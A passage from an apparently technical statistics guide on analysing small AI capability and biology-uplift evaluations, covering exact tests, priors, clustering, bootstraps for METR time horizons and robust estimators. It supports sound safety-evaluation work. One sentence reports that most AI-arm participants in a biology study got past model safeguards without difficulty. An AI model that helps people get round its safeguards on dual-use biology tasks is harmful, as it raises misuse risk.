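| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap a lot, but overlap is a poor test of whether the checkpoints differ. Fisher's exact test compares the counts directly. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If changing the checkpoint made no difference, all 167,960 ways of choosing which nine succeeded were equally likely. In 62,120 of them, the split is at least as uneven as three against six, so p = 62,120/167,960 ≈ 0.37. A split this uneven would not be unusual if the change made no difference.

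The completion rate may still have changed. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives an interval for the difference that runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed roughly 42 attempts per checkpoint, and a few more with Fisher's test. AISI also had evidence besides these counts. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that network before.

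Some decisions don't require the comparison. The first success was enough to show that the model can complete this network, and no number of failures by other models could have shown that it can't. For decisions that depend on how often it succeeds, the April result already made rates below about 7% implausible. All of these figures apply only to this network and the computing budget AISI allowed, and the models were still improving as they approached that limit. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so neither interval estimates the success rate against a defended network.

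### Reshuffling the invented trial

Fisher's test works by listing the ways that chance could have arranged the results. The same idea works for scores, and a randomized trial gives it a firm basis. Suppose the AI system made no difference to anyone in the invented trial. The person who scored 85 with AI would then have scored 85 without it, and so on for the other fifteen. The scores are fixed, and chance decided only who got which label. Researchers could have assigned eight of the sixteen people to the AI arm in

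16!/(8! × 8!) = 12,870

equally likely ways. For each of them, the analyst works out the difference in means that the trial would have shown. In 518 of the assignments, the AI arm leads by at least the observed 16 points, and in another 518 the control arm does. The two-sided p-value is 1,036/12,870, or about 0.08. Welch's t-test gives 0.10 on the same data.

This randomization test does not assume normally distributed scores or equal variances, but its null hypothesis is strict: AI access changed nobody's score. A null hypothesis of no average effect would be weaker, because it would still hold if the AI system helped half the participants and hindered the other half equally. The p-value also applies only to these sixteen people and does not show that another sixteen would respond in the same way.

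Of the 518 assignments in which the AI arm leads by at least 16, all have the 85 in the AI arm and 511 have the failed run in the control arm. The result therefore depends on the assumption that this person's run would have failed in either arm. If the AI software crashed and ruined the run, the null hypothesis is false for a reason unrelated to uplift.

The analyst also has to choose what to compare. If the scores are replaced with their ranks from 1 to 16, so that the 85 counts only as the highest score, the same 12,870 assignments give a two-sided p-value of 0.028. Comparing means with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in favor of the AI arm, gives 0.040. Someone who picked among these tests after seeing the scores could choose whether to report a significant result, so the trial plan should specify the statistic and the direction in advance.

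To get an interval, the analyst subtracts each candidate effect from every AI-arm score, repeats the test, and keeps the effects that the test doesn't reject. For the invented trial, the 95% interval includes zero because the p-value for no effect is above 0.05. This method assumes that the AI system adds the same number of points to everyone's score, which seems implausible when the AI-arm scores include both 0 and 85.

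With three people per arm, a randomization test has only 20 possible assignments, so its two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10, however large the effect. Five per arm gives 252 assignments, so a p-value below 0.05 is possible. In the Los Alamos pilot, though, comparing three first-attempt successes in one arm with one in the other gives p = 0.52.

### What a prior does with ten attempts

A Bayesian analysis combines the prior with the data to produce a posterior, the updated probabilities for every possible value. The 95% credible interval is the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. For a success rate, a convenient prior is the beta distribution, which works like a record of imaginary attempts. A Beta(a, b) prior has the weight of a successes and b failures, and after k real successes in n attempts the posterior average is

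(a + k)/(a + b + n).

The table shows how much the choice of prior can matter for AISI's first result, 3 successes in 10 attempts. Under the flat prior, every success rate is equally plausible. The low and high priors have averages of 10% and 90%, and each counts as ten imaginary attempts.

| Prior | Average after 3 of 10 | 95% credible interval | Average after 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 33% | 11% to 61% | 30% |
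| Low, Beta(1, 9) | 20% | 6% to 40% | 28% |
| High, Beta(9, 1) | 60% | 38% to 80% | 35% |

With ten attempts, the estimate can be 20% or 60% depending on the prior, while with a hundred it stays between 28% and 35%. The flat prior gives nearly the same interval as Wilson's method. Before April 2026, the low prior would have been easy to defend because no model had completed the network. The high prior would have been hard to defend, but nothing in the calculation shows this. The high prior even gives a narrower interval than the flat prior, because it has the same effect as adding extra attempts to the data. Anyone who reports a Bayesian interval from ten attempts should therefore also report the prior, and preferably the result under an alternative prior.

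### Nine completions among 153 people

The research organisation Active Site ran the laboratory trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician assigned 77 of them to use AI models alongside the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions, without instruction from staff. The assessors didn't know which arm each result came from. The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, and anyone who left early counted as not completing them.

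*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports only nine completions, four in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%). The risk ratio, one rate divided by the other, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The team had registered a test based on the bell curve, but switched to Fisher's exact test because there were so few completions. They made the switch before learning who was in which arm. The one-sided p-value was 0.759. It is above 0.5 because the test was for an advantage in the AI arm, and the control arm's completion rate was slightly higher.

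The interval ranges from AI access cutting completion by three quarters to AI access more than doubling it. The team had planned the trial around much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion study, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) predicted 12% and 27%. The result surprised most of them, according to an account written for METR by one of the people who ran the trial.

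The trial contradicts those forecasts on the absolute scale but not on the ratio scale. The forecasters expected a gap of 15 percentage points, which is outside the trial's interval of −9.9 to 6.9 points, but they also expected a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval for the ratio. The clearest finding is that very few novices finished, with or without AI. This is good news about the danger in mid-2025, but it isn't strong evidence that AI doesn't help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that after seeing the results, most forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly, which seems reasonable.

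The forecasts could also have served as a prior. If an analyst had given them the weight of ten people per arm, the estimated rates would have become 6.7/87 = 7.7% with AI and 6.2/86 = 7.2% without, and their ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 1.07. A prior worth 20 people could reverse the direction of a result from 153 participants because the ratio depends on only nine completions.

### Pooling the five tasks

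Participants succeeded about 280 times across the five tasks, and the primary outcome uses little of that information. Active Site therefore fitted Bayesian models to all five tasks together. One way to combine tasks is to assume that AI access helps equally with all of them, which is probably false. Keeping them separate avoids that assumption but leaves very little data on the hard ones. Partial pooling is a compromise. It treats each task's true effect as a draw from a common distribution and pulls each task's result towards the average. In a simple version,

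estimate for a task = w × (the task's own result) + (1 − w) × (average over tasks), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the task's own result, and τ is the spread of true effects across tasks. A noisy result gets a small w, so it moves far towards the average.

One of the core tasks had a risk ratio of 0.85, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.69. Ratios are best averaged as logarithms, and on that scale the standard error is about 0.35. Suppose the average ratio over all tasks is 1.35. If the true effects differ little between tasks, with τ = 0.2, this task's own result gets a weight of w = 0.24 and its estimate becomes 1.21. If they differ a lot, with τ = 1, then w is 0.89 and the estimate is 0.89. So the same data can yield an estimate of modest benefit or modest harm, depending on τ. Five tasks provide little data for estimating τ, so its prior has a lot of influence.

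Active Site's model is more elaborate because it works with individual participants and allows for differences in their skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives a pooled risk ratio of 1.32 for completing the core sequence (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a hypothetical new task of a similar kind, the ratio is 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI access helps.

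Pooling roughly halved the width of the interval for the core sequence on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all of the narrowing was at the lower end, which rose from 0.24 to 0.69, while the upper end fell only from 2.62 to 2.35. Pooling therefore made it much less plausible that AI access was a serious hindrance. But a safety decision depends more on how large the uplift could be, and the pooled model adds little information about that beyond what the nine completions provide.

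The figure of 1.42 also requires a stronger assumption than 1.32 does, namely that the five tasks are a random sample from a larger population of similar tasks. Active Site chose them to represent one particular workflow. Participants could also decide which task to work on, and some tasks opened only after success on an earlier one. According to the paper, this makes it impossible to separate the effect of AI on a single task from the effects of difficulty, timing and who attempted it.

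The team decided to pool after seeing how few people had completed the tasks. It fitted four models and chose between them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores how well a model predicts results left out when fitting it. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Tasks pooled | Tasks independent |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for individual skill | −309.0 | −310.8 |
| Ignores individual skill | −362.7 | −364.9 |

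Allowing for skill improved the cross-validation score by more than 50 points, which strongly supports including it. Pooling the tasks improved the score by only about 2 points, which is almost no support. The case for pooling therefore depends on the assumption that similar tasks have similar effects, which is probably reasonable.

Choosing the model after the fact seems to have done little harm, since all four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, though they differed on individual tasks. But the team didn't decide to pool until the completion rates had turned out so low, and comparing four models can't make up for that. The same results would be more convincing if the team had included the pooled model in its plan.

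The priors also deserve more scrutiny. The paper describes them as weakly informative, meaning that they loosely constrain the estimates to a reasonable range. Many different priors fit that description, and one that has little effect with plenty of data may matter with five tasks. The published sensitivity analysis compares the four models. Rerunning the chosen model with wider and narrower priors on τ would also be useful, and anyone can do this because the analysis code is public.

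### Credit for partial progress

Active Site also used a finer measure than success or failure. Staff divided four of the tasks into ordered steps and recorded the furthest step each person reached. For each task, an ordinal regression estimated how much AI access multiplied the odds of getting further. The probability that AI access helped ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across these tasks.

Like any graded score, this keeps information that a count of completions loses, but it depends on how staff define each step, as the later review of participants' notebooks showed. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, but this is much weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 independent comparisons, because the same people appear at every step and must pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones.

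The model also assumes that AI access multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step of a task. The AI arm was behind at only one step, the final step of the task with the risk ratio of 0.85. More people in that arm started the task, but fewer finished it. A single odds ratio for that task averages help at the beginning with a possible lack of help at the end, and the end matters most for whether a novice could do harm.

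## Participants, tasks and repeated attempts that are not independent

Active Site scored the same participants at all 22 steps, so one capable participant raises an arm's count at many steps. Most trials have a similar problem, because another task for the same participant, or another attempt by the same AI agent, usually costs less than a new participant or a new task. Results that resemble each other because they share a participant, a task family or a grader form a cluster. The usual formulas treat every result as independent, so they tend to give intervals that are too narrow when results are clustered.

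### Forty scores from eight people

Suppose the eight people in one arm each do five tasks, which gives forty scores. Someone with a talent for the work will do well on most of their five, so their fifth score is partly predictable from the other four and adds less than a score from a new person would. How much less depends on r, the correlation between two scores from the same person:

r = s_p² / (s_p² + s_e²).

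s_p is the standard deviation of people's true averages, and s_e is the standard deviation of one person's scores around their own average. r is close to 0 if people hardly differ, and close to 1 if each person gets nearly the same score every time.

The average of m scores from one person has variance s_p² + s_e²/m. For n people, the variance of the overall average is therefore larger than it would be with nm independent scores, by a factor of

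1 + (m − 1)r.

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With m = 5 and r = 0.5 it is 3, so the forty scores are about as informative as thirteen independent ones. An analyst who treated the scores as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, and their 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 74% of the time.

Giving each person more tasks soon adds little, because one person's scores are never worth more than 1/r independent scores, which is two when r = 0.5. If eight people did a hundred tasks each, their 800 scores would be worth just under 16 independent ones.

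The simplest remedy is to average each person's scores and analyze the averages. The sixteen scores in the invented trial could be such averages, and the intervals calculated from them would not change. But this analysis treats the tasks as fixed, so the interval applies only to other people doing the same five tasks.

Having few tasks can limit a conclusion as much as having few participants. AISI ran all ten attempts per model on one simulated network, and more attempts on that network couldn't show how much the success rate varies between networks.

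### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which a model succeeds half the time. The data are clustered at two levels, with attempts grouped by task and similar tasks grouped into families. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in 79 families, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). A family contains between one and 20 tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times, so its horizon is based on about 1,800 passes and failures.

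METR fits a logistic curve to those results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve is easier to read as odds, p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. A model with a one-hour horizon and β = 1 has odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on a four-hour task.

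For the interval, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples at each level in turn:

1. Draw 79 families from the 79, with replacement.
2. Within each family drawn, draw as many tasks as it contains, with replacement.
3. Within each task drawn, draw as many attempts as the model made, with replacement.
4. Refit the curve and record h.
5. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

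Resampling the 1,800 attempts directly would be simpler, but it would treat METR's 228 tasks as the only ones it could have chosen, because nearly all of them would appear in every resample. Repeated attempts at the same task also provide much of the same information. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent and the fitted curve were right, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

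Attempts can be dependent even when one doesn't influence the next. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty in ways the curve doesn't capture, so a model may pass all eight attempts at one two-hour task and fail all eight at another. An eighth attempt at the same task then adds very little information, far less than a task from a new family would.

Resampling at every level adds slightly too much width to the interval. The results for each family already include the luck of its particular tasks and attempts, and resampling the lower levels adds that luck again. In a trial with eight people, five tasks each and r = 0.5, this excess almost exactly cancels the factor of 7/8 by which the bootstrap understates the variance. The interval would still be too narrow, because about 1.96 standard errors on each side is too few for eight people.

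### Weights for redundancy

When METR fits the curve, it gives each task a weight of 1/√k, where k is the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four tasks that are each the only one in their family. The family would count as 16 tasks if every task had equal weight, and as one if every family did.

The design effect suggests that a family's total weight should be k/(1 + (k − 1)r), the number of independent tasks it is worth if any two of its k tasks have correlation r. That equals METR's √k only when r = 1/(1 + √k), which is 0.41 for a family of two and 0.2 for a family of 16. METR's rule therefore fits best if tasks in large families resemble each other less than tasks in small ones, and there is no obvious reason why they should. The rule is a rough compromise, but METR found that dropping the weights changes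 horizons by less than 10%.

These weights correct for redundancy and do nothing about outliers. They depend only on family size, which METR knows before any model attempts a task. A task with a freakish result counts as much as the others in its family, and a task alone in its family gets full weight however strange its result is. (METR has separately tried curve fits that limit the influence of extreme results.)

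Even with the weights in place, a few tasks can change the estimate a lot, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 public tasks. METR traced Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks almost entirely to RE-Bench, a set of five research engineering tasks. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. METR considered the high scores legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 was therefore probably strong at one kind of task, and the suite happened to include several such tasks near the top of its range.

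### What the time-horizon intervals leave out

The intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions, so an estimate of two hours has a range of one to four hours. The intervals are wider for the strongest models because few tasks are long enough to test those models. When the suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR that they had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Time Horizon 1.1 then raised that number to 31 (METR, 2026).

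The growth of time horizons is easier to measure than the horizon of any one model because every model attempts the same tasks. A suite that happens to be easy raises all the horizons together and hardly changes their growth rate. In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240 days, which is much narrower than the interval for any one model. To compare two models, an analyst should apply the same resampled tasks to both and look at the ratio of their horizons, because checking whether two separate intervals overlap doesn't account for the shared tasks.

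These intervals only partly reflect errors in the recorded task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For the 29% of tasks without a valid human time, METR used an expert's estimate, and about 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. Resampling tasks captures some of this scatter, since a task with the wrong length looks oddly easy or hard, but it doesn't capture a bias that the errors cause in every resample. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

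METR tried to correct for noise in the task lengths, which lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. To do this, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. METR treats the result as very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60% for frontier models.

METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates task lengths, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including those attempts moved horizons the other way, raising them by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3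 in either direction, about as far as a typical interval extends. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The bootstrap also refits the same type of curve each time, so it can't show whether a different type would fit better. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty follow a flexible function of human time and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's alternative curves lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%, though these estimates generally stayed inside the intervals.

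METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help most in measuring the strongest models, if the tasks come from new families. But it is also hardest to time people on long tasks, so errors in task length may matter more.

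### Ten people and nearly 400 answers

Human trials have fewer levels but also far fewer clusters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the ten people from outside the sciences worked through 206 tasks from six benchmarks. Two people did each task on five of the benchmarks and one person did each task on the sixth, giving about 394 answers, or 39 per person. They switched between working with and without AI from one task to the next. The 47 participants with scientific training each stayed in one arm and mostly did a single long coding task, with 15 people per task.

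In the study's main result, which combines both groups, AI access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The paper's abstract describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose by a factor of roughly 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%.

For the 47 coders, repeated answers from one person are a minor issue. The main limit is that there were only four coding tasks. The AI arm was well ahead on two and slightly behind on another, and nobody in either arm scored on the fourth. Testing many more people on those four tasks would not show how AI affects such work in general.

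For the other ten people, what limits precision depends on how much the benefit of AI varies from person to person. Each worked both with and without AI, which largely cancels out differences in general ability but not differences in how well they use AI. The study has only ten people from whom to estimate those remaining differences, however many questions they answer.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. On a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies a standard error of about 0.245. Suppose it left out variation between people entirely, and that people's own odds ratios had a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, so that about two thirds of them lay between 1.5 and 11. If all the evidence came from the ten, the standard error would become

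√(0.245² + 1²/10) ≈ 0.40.

With the t multiple for ten people (2.26), the interval would run from about 1.7 to 10. So the conclusion that AI helped still holds under a harsh assumption, but the size of the benefit becomes much less certain.

The researchers accounted for clustering when they analysed qualitative outcomes such as word count and expressed confidence. They fitted mixed models, which estimate the effect of AI together with how much participants and questions vary. Some of these models also let the effect of AI differ between people. If a model failed to fit, the researchers switched to simpler regressions with standard errors adjusted for clustering. For accuracy, the paper mentions only an adjustment for variability.

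One of the qualitative results may count people more than once. The paper reports that 89.6% of participants with AI access gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. Only 57 people took part, but the percentages in that column of the table all match whole numbers out of 77, and no denominator of 57 or less fits them all. Perhaps the researchers counted people once for each benchmark they worked on. If so, 89.6% (69 of 77) is the share of records rather than of people, and an interval that treated the 77 records as independent would be too narrow.

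### When clusters are few

The usual adjustment for clustering is a cluster-robust standard error. It adds up the unexplained part of the results within each cluster and uses the variation between those totals to estimate the uncertainty. This works well with a hundred clusters, but with only ten the estimate is erratic and usually too small. A bootstrap that resamples whole people instead of individual answers has the same weakness when there are only eight people.

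The economists Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed a better method in 2008, the wild cluster bootstrap. For a test of whether AI access has any effect, it works as follows:

1. Fit a regression that assumes no effect, and record each result's residual, the gap between the actual and the predicted value.
2. Toss a coin for each person. On heads keep all of that person's residuals, and on tails reverse the sign of all of them.
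3. Add these residuals to the predictions to create an artificial data set.
4. Estimate the effect of AI in the artificial data and divide it by its cluster-robust standard error.
5. Repeat many times, and see how often the artificial ratio is at least as large, in either direction, as the ratio in the real data.

Reversing all of a person's residuals together preserves the correlation between them. Every artificial trial also has the same people doing the same tasks in the same arms, whereas ordinary resampling may leave out a crucial person. Because the method divides by a standard error calculated in the same flawed way each time, much of the flaw cancels. The 2008 paper addressed studies with five to thirty clusters. In its simulations, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time could give them 10% of the time with standard methods, and the new method could bring the rate back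 to about 5%.

The method still needs a reasonable number of clusters. With five people there are only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of coin tosses, and reversing every toss only changes the sign of the ratio, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. Ten people give 1,024 combinations, which is plenty. Later work replaced the coin with a draw from six multipliers, which gives more combinations but no more information about people. The method can also give very misleading results when only two or three clusters received the treatment, even if many did not.

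In a trial that randomized people to arms, the randomization test from the previous section, applied to each person's average, is simpler and needs no assumption about residuals. The wild cluster bootstrap is more useful when people did different numbers of tasks or when the analysis has to adjust for prior skill. Neither method can account for a cluster that nobody recorded, such as the attempts marked by a grader who handled most of one arm.

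### Dividing a budget between people and tasks

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planning for them. Suppose each participant costs c_p to recruit and train, and each task costs a further c_t in pay, supervision and grading. An arm with n people doing m tasks each then costs n(c_p + m × c_t), and its average score has variance

s_p²/n + s_e²/(nm).

For a fixed budget B, n must be B/(c_p + m × c_t). Substituting this gives

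variance = (s_p² + s_e²/m)(c_p + m × c_t)/B.

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on m. One, s_p² × c_t × m, grows with m because extra tasks use up money that could have paid for people. The other, s_e² × c_p/m, shrinks because extra tasks average out a person's good and bad days. The total is smallest where the two are equal:

m = √((c_p/c_t) × (s_e²/s_p²)).

Suppose each arm has a budget of $12,000, and costs are $900 per person and $100 per task. If s_p and s_e are both 15 points, then r = 0.5 and the best number of tasks is √(9 × 1) = 3. Each row of the table uses the whole budget.

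| Tasks per person | People per arm | Scores per arm | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 8.7 points | ± 18 points |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 7.7 | ± 16 |
| 6 | 8 | 48 | 8.1 | ± 17 |
| 11 | 6 | 66 | 9.0 | ± 20 |
| 15 | 5 | 75 | 9.8 | ± 23 |

The design with 75 scores per arm is less precise than the one with 12 because it has fewer people. Having fewer people widens the interval by increasing both the standard error and the t multiple.

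The best m depends on r, which nobody knows before the trial and which a small pilot can't estimate well. In this example the best m would be 6 if r were 0.2, and between 1 and 2 if r were 0.8. But precision changes slowly near the optimum, and giving each participant six tasks instead of three raises the standard error by only about 5%. The formula also doesn't account for the value of having different tasks. If everyone does the same three, the results provide little evidence about a fourth, so it makes sense to spread a larger pool of tasks across participants.

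### Letting each person work in both arms

All the designs in the table keep each person in one arm. If people do some tasks with AI and some without, as the ten non-scientists did, each person serves as their own control. With N people doing m tasks each, half in each condition, the difference has variance

s_d²/N + 4s_e²/(Nm),

where s_d is the standard deviation of the benefit that different people get from AI. The spread in general ability, s_p, no longer appears.

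The $24,000 for both arms would pay for 16 people doing six tasks each. If s_d is 10 points, the standard error is about 4.0 points, compared with 7.7 for the best design in the table. Separate arms would need nearly four times the budget to match that precision.

When each person works both with and without AI, work in one condition can affect later work in the other, which is called carry-over. Someone who learns a technique from an AI system on Monday still knows it on Tuesday when the AI is switched off. Suppose this adds 6 points to any control task that comes straight after an AI task. If people alternate and half of them start with AI, five sixths of the control tasks get the boost, so a true uplift of 16 points appears as 11. Adding people doesn't reduce this error, which is dangerous in a safety evaluation because it understates the uplift. Carry-over can also overstate the uplift,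 if people get used to AI and stop trying when they lose it.

The within-person design can still be more accurate. A standard error of 4.0 and a bias of 5 give a typical error of √(4.0² + 5²) ≈ 6.4 points, compared with 7.7 for separate arms. The carry-over would have to reach about 8 points before separate arms did better. An AI agent that starts each run with no memory of the last has no carry-over, so there is little reason not to give two models the same tasks.

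Researchers can reduce the bias by having each human participant finish all the tasks in one condition before starting the other, with half of the participants starting with AI. Only half of the control tasks then come after any use of AI. Researchers can also check for carry-over by comparing control scores between people who had already used AI and people who hadn't. But this compares eight people with eight others, and in this example its standard error is 8.7 points, too large to reliably detect a carry-over of 8 points. The decision to use this design therefore has to depend mostly on the tasks, and on whether what someone learns from AI on one task would help them with the next.

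## What down-weighting an outlier does to the estimate

A within-person design has a smaller standard error but some bias from carry-over. Down-weighting an outlier involves a similar trade-off, though analysts often decide to do it after they have seen the scores. In the invented trial, most of the spread in the AI arm comes from the failed run (0) and the disputed grade (85), so giving them less weight makes the interval much narrower. Whether the estimate also gets closer to the truth depends on what produced those two scores.

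### Four ways to limit an extreme score

Removal deletes a score and averages the rest. Trimming deletes a fixed number of scores from each end of an arm, whatever their values. Winsorizing keeps every participant but replaces the most extreme scores with a limit, usually the nearest remaining score. In the AI arm, the 0 becomes 30 and the 85 becomes 48.

The fourth method lets the data decide which scores are extreme. The statistician Peter Huber proposed it in 1964, and *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Huber, reprinted 1992) describes estimators that lie between the mean and the median. The mean minimizes the squared distances to the scores and the median minimizes the plain distances. Huber's M-estimator uses squared distances for nearby scores and plain distances for remote ones. The result is a weighted average in which a score x has the weight

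w = 1 if |x − m| ≤ ks, and w = ks/|x − m| if it is further away.

Here m is the estimate, s is a measure of spread, and k is a constant, commonly 1.345. For s, analysts usually take the scaled median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when scores follow a bell curve. For the AI arm, the calculation goes like this:

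1. The median score is 39.5.
2. The median distance from 39.5 is 7 points, so s = 7 × 1.4826 ≈ 10.4.
3. The limit is ks = 1.345 × 10.4 ≈ 14 points. Six scores are within it and keep full weight. The 0 is 39.5 points away and gets a weight of 14/39.5 ≈ 0.35, while the 85 is 45.5 points away and gets 0.31.
4. The weighted average is 39.2. Recalculating the weights around the new average and repeating hardly changes it.

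Down-weighting the outliers gives the same final estimate as moving the 0 up to 25.2 and the 85 down to 53.1, each 14 points from the centre, and taking the ordinary mean. A score with a weight of 0.35 therefore doesn't count for a third as much in every sense.

| Method | Control | AI arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.0 | 40.0 | 16.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one score off each end | 23.8 | 39.2 | 15.3 |
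| Winsorized mean, one score at each end | 24.0 | 39.1 | 15.1 |
| Huber's M-estimator | 23.8 | 39.2 | 15.3 |
| Median | 23.5 | 39.5 | 16.0 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the 0 and the 85 happen to lie almost equally far from the centre on opposite sides. The difference in means changes by 12 points depending on whether the analyst removes only the 0 or only the 85. Huber's estimate changes by 4.4 points, from 17.7 without the 0 to 13.3 without the 85. It therefore depends less on what the analyst decides about these two people, which is an advantage provided it estimates the quantity the trial was meant to measure.

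### Influence and breakdown

*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) reviews two measures that statisticians use to describe robustness. One is the influence function, which describes how far an estimate moves when a tiny amount of contamination appears at a given point. A score's influence on the mean grows without limit as the score gets farther from the centre, while its influence on Huber's estimator grows only until that distance reaches ks and then stays constant.

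If another grader lowered the disputed score from 85 to 60, the mean of the AI arm would fall by 3.1 points, but Huber's estimate wouldn't change. It also wouldn't change if the grader raised the score to 100. This protects the estimate from a typing error, but it makes the estimate the same whether a novice did fairly well or solved the whole task.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. One bad score is enough to do this to the mean. A trimmed mean that drops one score from each end can withstand one bad score, but not two on the same side. The median has a breakdown point of about half, the highest possible for any estimator that shifts by the same amount when a constant is added to every score.

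An estimate can be badly wrong long before it breaks down. Adrover, Berrendero and colleagues, in *Globally Robust Inference*, calculated the largest bias that contamination can cause in Huber's estimator, in standard deviations of the good data:

| Share of bad data | Largest bias |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.74 |
| 40% | 2.63 |

Two scores in eight is 25%. For that share, Adrover and colleagues also give a bound of 0.76 × s, where s is the estimated spread. For the AI arm, this is about 8 points, or half the estimated uplift. The bound comes from large-sample theory, so it is only a rough guide for eight people, but it doesn't shrink as a trial grows.

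### What the theory takes for granted

Most of these results start from a contamination model, in which the distribution of the data is

F = (1 − ε)G + εH.

G is the distribution of interest, usually a bell curve, H can be any distribution, and ε is the share of data that comes from H. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) explains that this model shaped the general strategy of robust statistics, which is to find the cases from H and reduce their influence. The target is the centre of G, so anything from H is a nuisance by definition. An analyst can't use the model to establish that the 85 came from H. If that participant learned to use the AI system very well, the score belongs to G, which is then not a bell curve.

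Much of the classical work also assumes symmetry. *Robust Estimation of Location* (1967) compared trimmed and winsorized means on symmetric distributions with a single peak, and *A Note on Huber's Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1972) defined Huber's nearly normal model as a set of symmetric distributions. The mean, median and trimmed mean of a symmetric distribution are equal, so choosing between them affects only the precision of the estimate. They differ when the distribution is skewed, so trimming changes the quantity being estimated.

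Suppose AI access does nothing for nine people in ten but raises the tenth person's score by 50 points. The average uplift is 5 points. An AI arm of eight people has an 81% chance of including at most one such person, and dropping the top score would remove anyone who benefited. A bigger trial wouldn't help much. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, trimming an eighth of the scores from each end gives an estimated uplift of about 1.5 points even with unlimited participants. Comparing medians gives about 1.1 points.

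Someone deciding whether the AI system is useful to a typical novice might reasonably prefer the smaller figures. But a safety evaluation often has to consider the person who does far better than the rest. In this example, a random group of 20 people has an 88% chance of containing at least one who gains 50 points. Even the mean is a poor summary of that risk, and a more direct measure is the share of people who pass a mark chosen in advance. With a pass mark of 60, one of the eight people in the invented AI arm passed, and the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.3% to 53%. This interval is very wide, but it is for the relevant quantity. Removing the 85 as an outlier would leave no passes among seven people.

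### Why the interval shrinks

Removing scores from the AI arm has these effects on the difference and on Welch's t-interval:

| Removed from the AI arm | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.0 | −3.9 to 35.9 |
| The 0 | 21.7 | 4.5 to 39.0 |
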